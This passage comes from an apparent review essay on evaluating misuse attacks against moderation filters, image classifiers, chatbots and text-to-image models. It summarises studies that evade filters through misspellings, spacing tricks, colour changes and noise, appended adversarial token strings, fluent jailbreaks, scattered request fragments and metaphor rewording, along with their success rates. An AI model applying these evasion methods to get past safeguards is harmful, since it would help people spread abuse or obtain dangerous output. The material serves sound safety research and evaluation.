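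The view that better fits a misuse attacker depends on how often the attacker needs to succeed. A person who wants one harmful answer can stop at the first success, so nearly all their effort goes into the search, as Gilmer and colleagues would expect. Once someone shares a working jailbreak with thousands of others, how reliably it works again matters far more than how long it took to find.

In a footnote to the 2018 paper, Goodfellow also defends basic research on small perturbations. He argues that it can reveal fundamental shortcomings of neural networks and may later help with the kinds of security the paper discusses. The 2014 work had treated small perturbations as an easily scored toy problem, in the hope that solutions would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 this had not happened. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions amounted to optimising the score directly and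 seemed not to work under other threat models.

There are other good reasons to study the toy problem, and they don't depend on any claim about what misuse attackers do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which Goodfellow wrote with Nicholas Carlini and others, points out that small input changes can make a classifier that outperforms people do no better than random guessing. Robustness therefore measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy misses. Rando and colleagues add that researchers who can't solve a small, well-defined problem have little hope of solving jailbreaks. They ask researchers to state whether a paper is about real security or scientific understanding, so that readers can judge it accordingly.

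### What carries over from one action space to another

Suppose that every input in action space A also belongs to a larger action space B. Write W for the set of inputs that get past a given safeguard and give the attacker what they want. An attack found in A is an input x that belongs to both A and W. Since x also belongs to B, it is an attack there too:

if x ∈ A ∩ W and A ⊆ B, then x ∈ B ∩ W.

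Robustness does not carry over in the same way. A safeguard is robust in A if no member of W lies in A, which leaves open how many lie in the rest of B:

A ∩ W = ∅ does not imply B ∩ W = ∅.

In the earlier example of a filter tested on rewrites of a thousand known threats, A is the set of rewrites and B is every threat that anyone could write. A rewrite that gets past the filter is a problem in both spaces, but a filter that catches every rewrite may still miss other threats in B.

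When the starting input is harmful, most of the five action spaces are nested. An invisible change to a prohibited image preserves its content, an image that preserves the content still carries that kind of payload, and an unconstrained attacker may submit either. Non-suspicious inputs do not fit neatly into this sequence, because a polite letter can look genuine without carrying a payload, and a virus can carry one while looking suspicious.

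Results on images support the warning about defences. Brown, Carlini and colleagues note in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) that protecting a classifier against small changes to every pixel does not protect it against small rotations. Gilmer and colleagues altered the background of images to fool, every time, a digit classifier that nobody had beaten with small pixel changes.

The same logic can be used to check published results. An attacker with more freedom can always copy one with less, so extra freedom cannot make a safeguard harder to beat. When a paper reports that it does, which Gilmer and colleagues call "hardness inversion", the researchers probably searched the larger space badly. Suppose free rewriting got fewer threats past a filter than synonym swaps did, starting from the same messages. A weak rewriting method would be a more likely explanation than a strong filter.

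Attack results carry over from one setting to another only if success means the same thing in both. A misuse attacker succeeds only if the result is still harmful. Many synonym attacks recorded as successful changed the meaning of the text, and a threat rewritten that loosely may no longer be a threat. Likewise, getting a request past a chatbot's input filter doesn't help the attacker if the answer is harmless.

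Meaning preservation has a legitimate place in security testing. If an attacker rewrites a harmful message without changing its meaning, the new version is also harmful, and a safeguard that lets it through has failed. But an attack can also succeed without preserving meaning, so a test that requires it will exclude other attacks that work just as well.

The larger space also has to contain the smaller one in practice. A researcher may set the exact value of every pixel, but a platform that compresses uploaded photographs may destroy those changes before they reach its classifier. An attacker who loses their account after one failure might also never find an input that took a researcher thousands of queries to find, though the input will still work for someone who copies it.

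To show that a safeguard is robust in a large action space, researchers have to test it there, which takes more work than testing near known examples. Brown and colleagues designed such a test as a contest. Attackers could submit any picture that was unmistakably a bird or a bicycle, whether they found it by trial and error or by optimisation. Because there was no starting input to supply a label, a panel of people had to agree unanimously on what each picture showed. A single confident mistake was enough to defeat a model. Models could decline to answer, so the organisers also required each one to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. Without that rule, a model could have won by refusing everything, much as a content filter could avoid missing any threats by blocking every message.

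## Text and image moderation: evading the filter while keeping the message

When someone posts an insult or a prohibited picture, the post itself does the harm, and only if people can still read or see it. A test of a moderation filter therefore needs two conditions. Write f(x′) for the filter's decision about a post x′, and let h(x′) be 1 if the people who receive the post would recognise the harmful content and 0 if they wouldn't. The attacker succeeds if

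f(x′) = allowed and h(x′) = 1.

This condition does not include an original x, although most researchers still start from one because known harmful posts are the easiest source of test material. The difficulty shifts to determining h(x′). A program can record whether a filter let a post through, but somebody has to decide whether the post is still harmful, and researchers have made that judgment in very different ways.

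### An early test of hate-speech filters

In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from four earlier papers and tried to get hateful posts past them. They assumed an attacker who controls the whole input and wants the message to reach its target, even if reading it takes some effort. Their program misspelled words, changed the spacing or added harmless text.

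Gröndahl and colleagues tested seven hate speech classifiers using F1, which combines how much hate speech a classifier catches with how much of the text it flags is hate speech. The best score is 1. The five classifiers that read text as whole words did worst, because they got almost no information from words they hadn't been trained on. When the researchers combined two kinds of edit, these classifiers' scores fell from between 0.36 and 0.79 to 0.01 or less. The other two, which read short runs of characters, both fell from 0.75, one to 0.52 and the other to 0.55. The same combination worked on Perspective, a Google service that rates the toxicity of comments from 0 to 1. Nine sample sentences scored at least 0.88 before the edits and at most 0.37 after them. Google labelled anything under 0.40 "unlikely to be considered toxic".

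Gröndahl and colleagues point out that adding hateful words to an ordinary message turns it into hate speech, but adding ordinary words to hate speech doesn't necessarily make it ordinary. Adding harmless text therefore works against a classifier that sums the evidence for and against, because the harmless words offset the hateful ones in the score but not for a reader. Perspective also made the opposite error. Its toxicity score for "You are great" rose from 0.03 to 0.82 when the researchers inserted a swear word, although the sentence was still a compliment.

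Retraining the classifiers on altered posts restored much of the lost performance for most of the edits. It did not help the word-based classifiers against one of the spacing changes, though the character-based ones could largely avoid that problem by ignoring spaces. These classifiers are old, so the particular numbers are a poor guide to current ones. A more important limitation here is that Gröndahl and colleagues did not show the altered posts to any readers. They argued, partly from research on reading, that people would still understand them.

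### Simple edits against standard attacks

Four years later, Chen and colleagues did ask readers. They had surveyed earlier work on text attacks and found that researchers mostly tested film reviews, textual entailment and news topics, which no one has much reason to attack. They picked five tasks with a plausible attacker, each with two public datasets: detecting misinformation, disinformation (in practice, fake product reviews), toxic language, spam, and sensitive information in documents. They named the collection Advbench. It is different from the later AdvBench, a list of harmful requests for testing chatbots.

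They also ranked what an attacker cares about. The top priorities are fooling the detector, preserving the "adversarial meaning", and keeping down the number of queries and the computing time. They ranked small changes and good writing lower, as things an attacker will give up if forced to choose. They didn't dismiss these entirely, since a fluent spam email or fake news story will probably get more of the response its author wants.

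Chen and colleagues object that most published attacks need hundreds of queries and rely on the classifier's confidence score. Someone posting on a social network sees only whether the post went up, so they gave every attack access only to the classifier's decision. They also added their own attack, ROCKET, which is made from a handful of simple edits collected from real users' posts, experienced practitioners, research papers and reports of competitions, and requires no knowledge of language processing.

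The table gives some of the results against a BERT classifier. Each entry lists the share of attempts that fooled the classifier, then the average number of queries. BERT-Attack is an established method that uses a language model to generate replacement words.

| Dataset | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive tweets | 10.4%, 78 queries | 56.8%, 139 queries | 72.4%, 19 queries |
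| Abusive Wikipedia comments | 12.5%, 202 queries | 40.4%, 451 queries | 64.2%, 79 queries |
| Computer-generated reviews | 18.2%, 360 queries | 94.6%, 401 queries | 97.2%, 37 queries |
| Satirical news | 2.9%, 1,889 queries | 30.6%, 5,102 queries | 4.4%, 324 queries |
| Spam from the Enron collection | 0.1%, 682 queries | 1.4%, 2,955 queries | 6.5%, 57 queries |

BERT-Attack had the highest success rate on five of the ten datasets and ROCKET on four. On the abusive tweets, DeepWordBug, an older attack that alters individual characters, beat both with a success rate of 85.4%. No attack got more than 6.5% of spam through. ROCKET used far fewer queries than BERT-Attack, but it still averaged 324 per news article, which is probably more than a platform would allow. The complaint about queries therefore applies to ROCKET too when the text is long.

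These rates count every text that changed the classifier's decision, whether or not it still did what the attacker wanted. Chen and colleagues asked three annotators to judge whether the adversarial meaning had survived in 100 pairs of original and altered texts for each attack. The annotators scored a text 2 if the meaning had survived perfectly, 1 if the text was ambiguous, and 0 if none of the meaning was left. On toxic language, ROCKET averaged 1.98, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. If each text received a whole-number score by vote, an average of 0.35 means that at least 65 of BERT-Attack's 100 texts were no longer abusive at all. Its 56.8% success rate on tweets would then fall to at most 20%, if the sample was typical.

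The older measures of quality give almost the reverse ranking. The tweets averaged about 14 words. TextFooler changed them by about 11 characters and added almost no grammatical errors. ROCKET changed them by 1,083 characters, mostly by adding text, and introduced 45 new errors. A researcher who required a small, grammatical, meaning-preserving change would have rejected ROCKET's tweets, although the annotators found the abuse intact in nearly all of them.

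The choice of attack also affects which defences appear effective. Chen and colleagues tested a defence that replaces suspiciously rare words with more common ones, a sensible response to synonym swaps. On the tweets, it restored 85% of TextFooler's successful examples but 13% of ROCKET's. All of these results concern a single classifier, and the annotators covered only two of the five tasks, so these gaps could well differ in size elsewhere.

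### Language models as moderators

Platforms have since begun to use large language models for moderation, and these models handle odd spelling and unfamiliar words much better than the classifiers of 2018 did. But attackers adapt, and a fixed set of altered posts doesn't show what happens when they keep trying. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests repeated attempts, starting from 5,002 posts on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms that had evaded moderation until users reported them. The researchers grouped similar posts into 229 clusters and had a language model rewrite each cluster using a shared strategy. The model did this for twelve rounds, revising its strategy after each one based on which rewrites the moderator had blocked.

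A rewrite receives two scores. The first, b, is 1 if the moderator lets it through and 0 if not. The second, c, runs from 0 to 1 and rates how recognisable the harmful intent still is. The rewrite counts as a success only if

b = 1 and c ≥ 0.5.

Neither condition limits how far the wording may move from the original.

Against seven large models acting as moderators, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attacks had an average success rate of 80.3%, ranging from 73.0% to 88.8%. The average was lowest for abusive posts (62.5%) and highest for pornographic ones (91.7%). Against six much smaller models, the average success rate was 91.2%. Three of these had extra training on real moderation data, which lowered the success rate by about three points for one and raised it slightly for the other two. The posts had already beaten at least one filter, so an average harmful post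 might succeed less often.

The language model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp both wrote the rewrites and judged whether their intent survived, which could make its verdicts unreliable. Jian and colleagues compared these verdicts with those of human annotators on a sample of rewrites that had passed moderation. When the model judged that the intent was still recognisable, people agreed 83.8% of the time. It made more mistakes when it judged that the intent was lost, rejecting rewrites that people found harmful, so the team regards its success rates as conservative.

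Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, altered how harmful text looked on the page and measured directly whether people still recognised it. They report that readers did so over 86% of the time, while thirteen moderation systems detected it less than 1% of the time.

### Digits, birds and bicycles

In a small 2018 experiment, Gilmer and colleagues tested what happens to an image defence when the attacker no longer has to keep changes small. They had in mind a filter that stops people from posting intimate pictures of a particular victim, where the attacker can alter a picture in any way that leaves the victim recognisable. They used handwritten digits as a harmless substitute, and required only that each altered picture clearly show the same digit as before.

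Gilmer and colleagues chose the strongest defence then known for images of digits. Its designers had trained the classifier to withstand any change of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and many researchers had failed to break it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues left the digit and a narrow margin around it alone but changed the background as much as they liked, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the classifier. The median number of queries before the classifier made a mistake was 6.

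Raising the limit of 0.3 would not solve the problem. A plain grey square, with every pixel at 0.5, differs from any picture by at most 0.5 per pixel, so a limit of 0.5 allows an image with no digit in it. Gilmer and colleagues note that their altered pictures lay so far from the originals that a limit wide enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits. Researchers set the limit so that they could give every picture within it the original's label, and a limit that wide would no longer let them do so.

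Gilmer and colleagues expected this result, since nobody had designed the defence for altered backgrounds, but it is still useful to know how completely the defence failed. It failed even though the attacker had to preserve the content of a particular picture and could not freely choose the input.

Brown and colleagues gave the attacker that choice in their bird-or-bicycle contest, where a panel of at least three people must agree unanimously on what each picture shows. For a bird, each member has to say that the picture definitely shows one and that they are confident nobody else on the panel would disagree. The bird must be real, complete and unobstructed, and must take up at least half of the picture. A defender who considers a picture ambiguous can appeal to a review board. Because these checks take time, each team may submit only ten pictures a day. The attackers have full access to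 the model and its code, and the first model to go 90 days without a confident mistake wins half of the prize money. The 2018 paper proposes the contest, with a warm-up round, and reports no contest results.

The contest lets a model abstain on every picture an attacker submits. On a platform, abstaining would probably mean sending the post to a human reviewer. The contest's 80% rule for ordinary pictures would let a model abstain on up to 200,000 of every million, an enormous amount of work for reviewers. The contest also excludes ambiguous pictures, which makes the scoring fair, but a real moderator can't refuse to consider a post because people disagree about it.

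Brown and colleagues also estimated how little of the space of possible images a test of small changes covers. They considered 229-by-229-pixel images with 256 possible values per pixel, and a limit that allows at most 32 of those values around each original. Even with 40,152 test images, the share of all possible images that lies within the limit of at least one of them is no more than

40,152 × (32/256)^52,441,

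because each image has 52,441 pixels. The number is too small to mean much in itself. Nearly all possible images are meaningless static, which no attacker wants to post, but the pictures that people would recognise are spread far beyond these neighbourhoods too.

The warm-up round used three fixed attacks, and the organisers showed that a defender could easily exploit this. Their deliberately uninteresting defence, which adds random noise to each picture and hides the model's confidence, completely stopped two of the three attacks without making the model any better at recognising birds.

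### Disguises that a filter has not seen

*Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) deals with that risk by withholding some of the attacks from training. The team, from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, designed 22 ways to disguise a picture, similar to ones they had seen people use against Google's own image filters. The disguises change colours, distort the picture, put it inside another one or lay something over it. Defenders may train on 19 of them, and the other three are only for testing.

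The pictures come from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and show animals, vehicles and household objects. ImageNet has over 100 breeds of dog, which even people would struggle to tell apart under a heavy disguise, so the team merged the labels into 16 broad categories such as "dog" and "boat". They then adjusted each disguise to mislead one strong model as much as possible while keeping the object recognisable. To check this, they looked at 50 examples and weakened the disguise if there were more than two they couldn't place in the right category.

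A model gets credit for a picture only if it names the right category under all three withheld disguises. This imitates an attacker who tries several disguises and needs only one to work. The best model scored about 62%. Some of the shortfall could come from disguises that make pictures unrecognisable. If each disguise did this to a different 4% of pictures, even a perfect viewer would lose 12 points, and the model's own errors would account for the remaining 26 or so. Stimberg and colleagues combined the correct answers of different models and similarly estimated that a score above 80% was realistic.

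Training on the 19 available disguises made even small models accurate on those 19 but gave only limited help with the three withheld ones. Several larger models that had never trained on any disguise did better than a smaller one that had trained on all 19. Training models to resist small, worst-case pixel changes, the standard defence in perturbation research, lowered their accuracy on the withheld disguises. This agrees with the digit experiment and goes a little further, since there the usual defence had only failed to help.

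The photographs and disguises don't quite match what a moderation filter has to handle. Recognising a disguised boat is a different task from recognising disguised pornography. The disguises were also fixed in advance, while a determined attacker would adjust them after each failure.

### Three commercial image filters

Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, tested filters that companies sell or give away: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud's SafeSearch. Their July 2026 audit took about 600,000 queries and used seven simple alterations that anyone could make with ordinary software, without any knowledge of the filter. Three are fixed colour changes, and the other four add blur or noise at an adjustable strength.

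To compare the services, they sent each one the same 1,000 pornographic images, first unaltered and then altered. They counted an attack as successful only if the service flagged the unaltered image and passed the altered one, which excludes images the service would have missed anyway. To keep blur and noise from destroying the picture, they used the strongest alteration that kept the MS-SSIM score above a set threshold. MS-SSIM compares the structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. The last column of the table uses one type of noise and a threshold of 0.6.

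| Service | Unaltered images flagged | Flagged images that passed after the most effective colour change | Flagged images that passed after added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 91.2% | 8.1% | 30.4% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 96.2% | 44.0% | 45.5% |
| Google SafeSearch | 98.5% | 6.3% | 31.7% |

Multiplying the rates suggests that, with added noise, OpenAI would still catch roughly 64% of images, Amazon 52% and Google 67%, assuming the images each service missed at first stay missed. Comparisons between companies need some care because Amazon and Google don't return a simple yes or no. The researchers had to decide which of their outputs counted as flagging an image, and a platform could choose differently.

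Omni-moderation is free to use, so Alecci and colleagues tested it more widely. Its weaknesses varied a lot with the content. The colour change that got 8.1% of the flagged pornographic images through worked on 34.7% of flagged images in a second collection of sexual, violent and self-harm pictures, and on 21.5% of flagged hateful memes. Averaged over all the alterations, self-harm images in the second collection were the easiest to get past the filter and violent ones the hardest. A company that tested the filter only on pornography would have overestimated how well it works.

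The audit leaves out images that a service failed to flag before they were altered. That is the right choice for measuring what an alteration does, but an attacker willing to post any pornographic image can use those images as they are. OpenAI's filter passed 8.8% of the unaltered images, Amazon's 3.8% and Google's 1.5%. By the formula for the test set attack, someone posting such images at random would need on average about 11, 26 and 67 attempts, respectively, to get one through. Against OpenAI's filter, a random unaltered image is about as likely to pass as a flagged image after the best colour change.

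Alecci and colleagues conclude that a platform shouldn't rely on one such service alone. They recommend combining several checks and having people review doubtful cases, but they did not test any such combination.

### What has to survive, and who decides

Stimberg and colleagues write that their disguises preserve the "original content intent", and Jian and colleagues require "intent preservation". Both phrases resemble the older requirement that an altered text keep its meaning, but in practice researchers have asked for quite different things.

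| Study | What had to survive | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Gröndahl and colleagues | The original message, even if harder to read | The researchers, by argument |
| Chen and colleagues | The harm that matters for the task, such as abuse | Three annotators, on two of the five tasks |
| Jian and colleagues | Harmful intent that people can recognise | A language model, with human checks on a sample |
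| Gilmer and colleagues | The same digit | A rule that left the digit alone |
| Brown and colleagues | An unmistakable bird or bicycle | At least three people, unanimously |
| Stimberg and colleagues | One of 16 kinds of object | The researchers, from 50 examples |
| Alecci and colleagues | Structural similarity to the original, for blur and noise | A formula |

Intent can survive a change of meaning, as with the second threat that got past the messaging filter. It can also be lost when the meaning, as measured by a thesaurus or a similarity model, stays the same. Replacing a slur with the neutral name for the same group keeps the reference to the same people but may remove most of the abuse. This is probably part of why word-substitution attacks did so badly with Chen and colleagues' annotators on toxic language.

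The payload also varies with the kind of content, and readers can't always see it. Anyone can tell whether a picture is pornographic or a tweet is abusive, but fake reviews are harder to identify. In one of the two review datasets that Chen and colleagues used, the label records whether a review was verified, which no annotator could work out from the words. DeepWordBug scored a perfect 2.00 on this task, but that may only mean that its altered reviews were still readable and still made the same claims about the product.

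Showing judges the original text could also lead them to overstate how much of the harm gets through. Chen and colleagues' annotators compared each altered text with its original, as did the language model that Jian and colleagues used. Someone who has just read the original insult will find it more easily in a garbled version than a recipient who sees only that version. Brown and colleagues' panel doesn't have this problem, because each judge sees only the submitted picture.

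Judges can also know too little to recognize what a post means. Many of the posts that Jian and colleagues collected use coded expressions that regular members of a community would understand but an outsider might not. The team had professional moderators write down what each one originally meant. An ordinary annotator might have marked some of these posts harmless, even though their intended readers understood them. The best judge of h(x′) is someone who knows about as much as the attacker's intended audience.

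The MS-SSIM threshold in the commercial audit requires an altered image to stay similar to its starting image, a requirement that a misuse attacker can ignore. The similarity score can also be a poor guide to whether the message survives. An altered meme might score high after its caption has become unreadable, and a mirrored photograph might score low although every viewer can see what it shows. In another part of the audit, Alecci and colleagues dropped the threshold and increased each alteration until OpenAI's filter changed its decision. One type of noise eventually got every flagged image through, but nobody checked whether viewers could still make out those images, so the result doesn't establish a 100% success rate for an attacker.

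People can't look at 600,000 images, but they can check a sample. To choose their sample size, Alecci and colleagues calculated that about 665 images would be enough to estimate a proportion to within five percentage points at 99% confidence. If the same number of altered images that had passed the filter were shown to viewers who had not seen the originals, the results would give a similarly precise estimate of the proportion that still carried their payload.

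## Generative models: free choice of input, harm judged in the output

With a chatbot or an image generator, the payload is in the output, so the condition for a successful attack has to include it. Write x for the input and M(x) for what the generator M produces from it. An input filter F screens x, an output filter O screens M(x), and a harm judge H, which may be a person, a rubric or another model, decides whether the output is harmful. A misuse attack succeeds if

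F(x) = pass, O(M(x)) = pass and H(M(x)) = harmful.

Refusal training belongs to M. A model that declines a request returns a refusal, which H rates as harmless.

The older definition looks quite different. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write it as the search for

max d(f(x), f(x̃)) over all x̃ in C(x),

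where x is a fixed input, C(x) is the set of permitted changes to it, and d measures how far the output of the model f moves. The fixed input does two jobs here. It determines which changes count, and its output is the standard of comparison. The condition for a misuse attack has no fixed input at all.

An attacker who could change an image without limit could almost always defeat an image classifier, simply by submitting a different picture. Researchers therefore used unlimited attacks to check their tests, and took a defence that still seemed to hold as a sign of a faulty test. Schwinn and colleagues note that this check doesn't carry over to chatbots, because in early 2025 even unlimited attacks on chatbots needed considerable manual effort to succeed.

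Whether a prompt is harmful depends on what the model does with it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a technical question about igniting fireworks material. OpenAI's o3 model, trained to refuse requests that looked malicious, answered one in full and refused the other, although both asked for the same information. A licensed technician and a would-be bomber could send identical text, so no single label on the text would suit both. GPT-5, trained to consider whether its answer was safe, withheld the figures and referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

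That training scored each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, h, and for safety, s, and rewarded the product

r = h × s.

A detailed but clearly dangerous answer receives no reward because s is 0, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives can still receive a substantial one. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The new method improved safety on requests of unclear intent. Safety stayed similar on openly malicious requests, with a small decline on the ones that sought help with wrongdoing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of work that takes this output-centred view. Intent still matters in OpenAI's policy, since a user who announces a plan to blow up a building gets a refusal even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

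However, intent does not count towards the success of an attack. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gives each conversation separate yes-or-no labels for intent and content, and flags the conversation if either label is yes. A company looking for dangerous users might well want that rule, but it would overcount successful attacks because it includes conversations with malicious intent and no harmful content.

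A harm judge sometimes needs the input as well as the output. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get a model to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with innocent ones, so that the answer looked harmless to anyone who had not read the request. A judge should therefore read both the request and the answer, as their newer classifier does. It also needs the input to detect when a model has merely repeated the user's own text. In both cases the input helps the judge interpret the answer, and how much the input differs from some original is irrelevant.

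### From appended strings to fluent jailbreaks

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented a well-known automated attack on chatbots that still fitted the meaning-preservation assumption. The attack left a harmful request r unchanged and appended a string s of tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model reads. The input was r + s, and a program could change only s.

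The program looked for strings that made the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request and restating it. A search that rewarded only an agreeable first word might have found a string telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke, and the model would then have agreed without answering the original request. Requiring the restatement in effect required the altered input to keep its original meaning.

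The attack got harmful answers from Vicuna, an openly available model, for 99 of 100 test behaviours. The strings also worked on commercial models that the program had not used in its search, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude. Those models are long out of date, and only the form of the attack matters here. The request r is a starting input and the string s is a perturbation. The right response to both r and r + s is a refusal, so researchers could carry the label over from r without reading s. A person could still see the request, and a defender who deleted s would recover it word for word.

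A fluent jailbreak has no separate part that can be deleted to uncover a plain harmful request. Its author writes ordinary language throughout, perhaps presenting the request as coursework or security research and moving gradually from general discussion to specifics. Deleting a sentence only makes the conversation vaguer. The fireworks question that o3 answered is a very short example, a single technical question with nothing attached.

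An input can also lack a legible request without being especially fluent. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that scatter pieces of a request through a longer, harmless text and leave the model to reassemble them. Deleting parts of the input then works against the defender, because each piece removed leaves less of the request to detect.

Such disguises can make the answer worse. The team applied two attacks of this kind to harmless science exam questions and gave them to Claude Opus 4. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. An attack can therefore get past both filters and still produce an answer too poor to use. A judge that checks only for refusals would miss this. The size of the drop also differed between the two attacks, so a better disguise might reduce accuracy much less.

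### What a particular goal still requires

An attacker with a specific harmful goal g needs an output y that serves it, and a judge H_g(y) determines whether it does. Someone trying to make a particular drug, for example, needs a workable answer about that drug, not instructions for picking a lock. The constraint that older research placed on the input now applies to the output.

An attacker who will accept any harm does not have even that constraint. Someone who wants a screenshot to embarrass an AI company can use any sufficiently shocking answer. An output counts if H_g(y) = harmful for at least one g, so this attacker succeeds whenever one with a particular goal would, and sometimes when that attacker would fail. In the informal experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated plain requests worked for 42% of the goals, so an attacker willing to try the whole list was certain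 to get something, even though one with a single goal from it might well have got nothing.

Judging harm in general is also harder than judging whether an output meets one narrow goal. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, separate risks that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaking private data, from risks whose definition people dispute. Some requests, such as those for encryption code, serve good and bad purposes equally, because both security developers and criminals write such code. They add that it may matter how much an answer provides beyond what a web search would. A judge of harm in general has to settle such questions for every topic that comes up, whereas a judge with one narrow goal can settle them once, with expert help.

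Much jailbreak research has used fixed lists of goals, which can bring back the starting input. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) defined a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′. They sorted the results into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. If a model was asked about bombs and explained how to make a bath bomb, they labeled the result unclear. By the same rule, a dangerous answer to some other question would also be unclear, although an attacker who wanted any harmful output would count it as a success.

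Their larger test set contained 317 prompts that both GPT-4 and an early Claude model had refused in their plain form. The best attacks succeeded on over 96% of the evaluated prompts, but this selection, like the one in the audit of commercial image filters, leaves out harmful requests that needed no modification.

A list is less of a problem if researchers use it only to score answers. Cunningham and colleagues gave participants eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and let them write any input they liked, without checking whether it resembled the question. The questions specified what the attacker wanted to know, which is reasonable for a threat model, but the results cover only the goals on the list.

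### Image generators and the original prompt

The same issues arise when the output is a picture. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a benchmark of 6,432 prompts for text-to-image models. The prompts fall into six categories (pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity), divided into 14 subcategories. They started with 12,251 prompts, had a language model rewrite them more clearly, removed near-duplicates, and tried the rest on two image generators. They then discarded prompts whose pictures did not show the intended harm.

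A prompt counted as risky only if it produced a risky picture, which depended partly on the generator. Prompts for explicit pornography produced at least one risky picture in two attempts 97.6% of the time with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older open model, but 20.8% of the time with PixArt, whose developers seem to have suppressed such images. People would also disagree more about some categories than others. For example, satirical pictures of political leaders count as risky here, but many people would want a generator to draw them.

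The next table shows how often prompts led to a risky picture when Zhang and colleagues added filters to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The keyword list and text classifier check the prompt, and the two image filters check the picture.

| Subcategory | No filter | Keyword list | Text classifier | Pornography image filter | General image filter | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 17.2% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
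| Weapons and conflict | 84.6% | 22.2% | 11.0% | 81.6% | 36.5% | 18.1% |
| Drug crimes | 74.1% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 72.6% | 24.7% | 1.0% |
| Company logos | 73.7% | 2.3% | 62.7% | 73.7% | 72.0% | 2.3% |
| Political figures | 91.4% | 17.8% | 30.7% | 91.2% | 75.7% | 17.7% |
| Average of all 14 | 79.0% | 11.9% | 24.7% | 66.2% | 51.0% | 9.0% |

(The published average for the text classifier is 17.0%, but its 14 results average 24.7%.)

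The keyword list appears to be the best single filter, but the researchers compiled it from the benchmark's own prompts, including the names of the politicians, companies and cartoon characters in them. A misuse attacker can choose other words. The team also tested five attacks using 50 prompts from each subcategory. One replaced risky words with invented ones that the generator still mapped to the intended meaning. Another had language models rewrite the prompt as a metaphor, so it resembles a fluent jailbreak more closely than the first does.

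| Protection | No attack | Invented words | Metaphors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 2% | 64% | 41% |
| Text classifier | 19% | 23% | 52% |
| Pornography image filter | 67% | 76% | 79% |
| General image filter | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| All four | 0% | 5% | 25% |

Invented words got past the keyword list but had little effect on the text classifier, which compares meanings. Metaphors worked well against both and got five times as many prompts past the four filters combined as invented words did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that image filters are more susceptible to attack, but their averages don't really show that, because the image filters missed nearly half or more of the risky prompts before any attack. The pornography filter's results on explicit pornography are more informative, because it had worked well on that material. Metaphors raised the share of those prompts that produced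 a risky picture from 14% to 58%. Since this filter checks only the picture, the rewording must have changed the pictures, and some of them may have been milder.

Another model decided which pictures were risky. The researchers told it which harmful elements to look for in each case, such as a particular weapon or logo, and it recognised 91.8% of the risky pictures in their test. This figure does not measure how often it flags harmless ones. The instructions tie the verdict to the original prompt, so a picture that is harmful in some unexpected way counts as safe.

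The formal definition of an attack in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* goes further in this direction. It requires

Sim(y′, x) > τ,

where x is the original blocked prompt, y′ is the picture that the attacker obtains, and τ is a chosen threshold. Such a score usually works like the sentence-similarity scores in text attacks, except that it compares a picture with a text. The reworded prompt can differ from x as much as the attacker likes, but the picture still has to match x.

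A high score means the picture shows roughly what the original prompt described, including details unrelated to harm. If the prompt asked for a bloody fight in a snowy market, a picture of two people arguing in the market might score fairly well, even without the violence. A picture of an equally bloody fight on a beach might score badly. An attacker who only wanted violent pictures would reject the first and keep the second.

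The similarity score matters more to an attacker who needs that particular scene. Someone forging evidence that a named politician took a bribe needs a picture of that politician taking a bribe in a believable place. Even then, a checklist of those requirements would be a better test than overall similarity, since a picture could match most of the prompt but show the wrong person.

### Are these problems harder than the old ones?

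Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older attacks on classifiers, and they have become more pessimistic. They titled a 2025 workshop version of their paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, and the version for a 2026 conference *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

Rando and colleagues argue that the problem is poorly defined because harm has no formal meaning and nothing limits the input in a way that would let researchers compare attacks. The contrast with image classifiers is fair, since an attack there meant a small change and a wrong label. It is less fair to research on text, where success rates depended so heavily on similarity thresholds that the problem was never as well defined as its formulas suggested. Judging the output at least confines the vagueness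 to H, and a narrow goal can remove most of it. Rando and colleagues themselves note that one can directly check whether planted instructions made an assistant send an unauthorised email.

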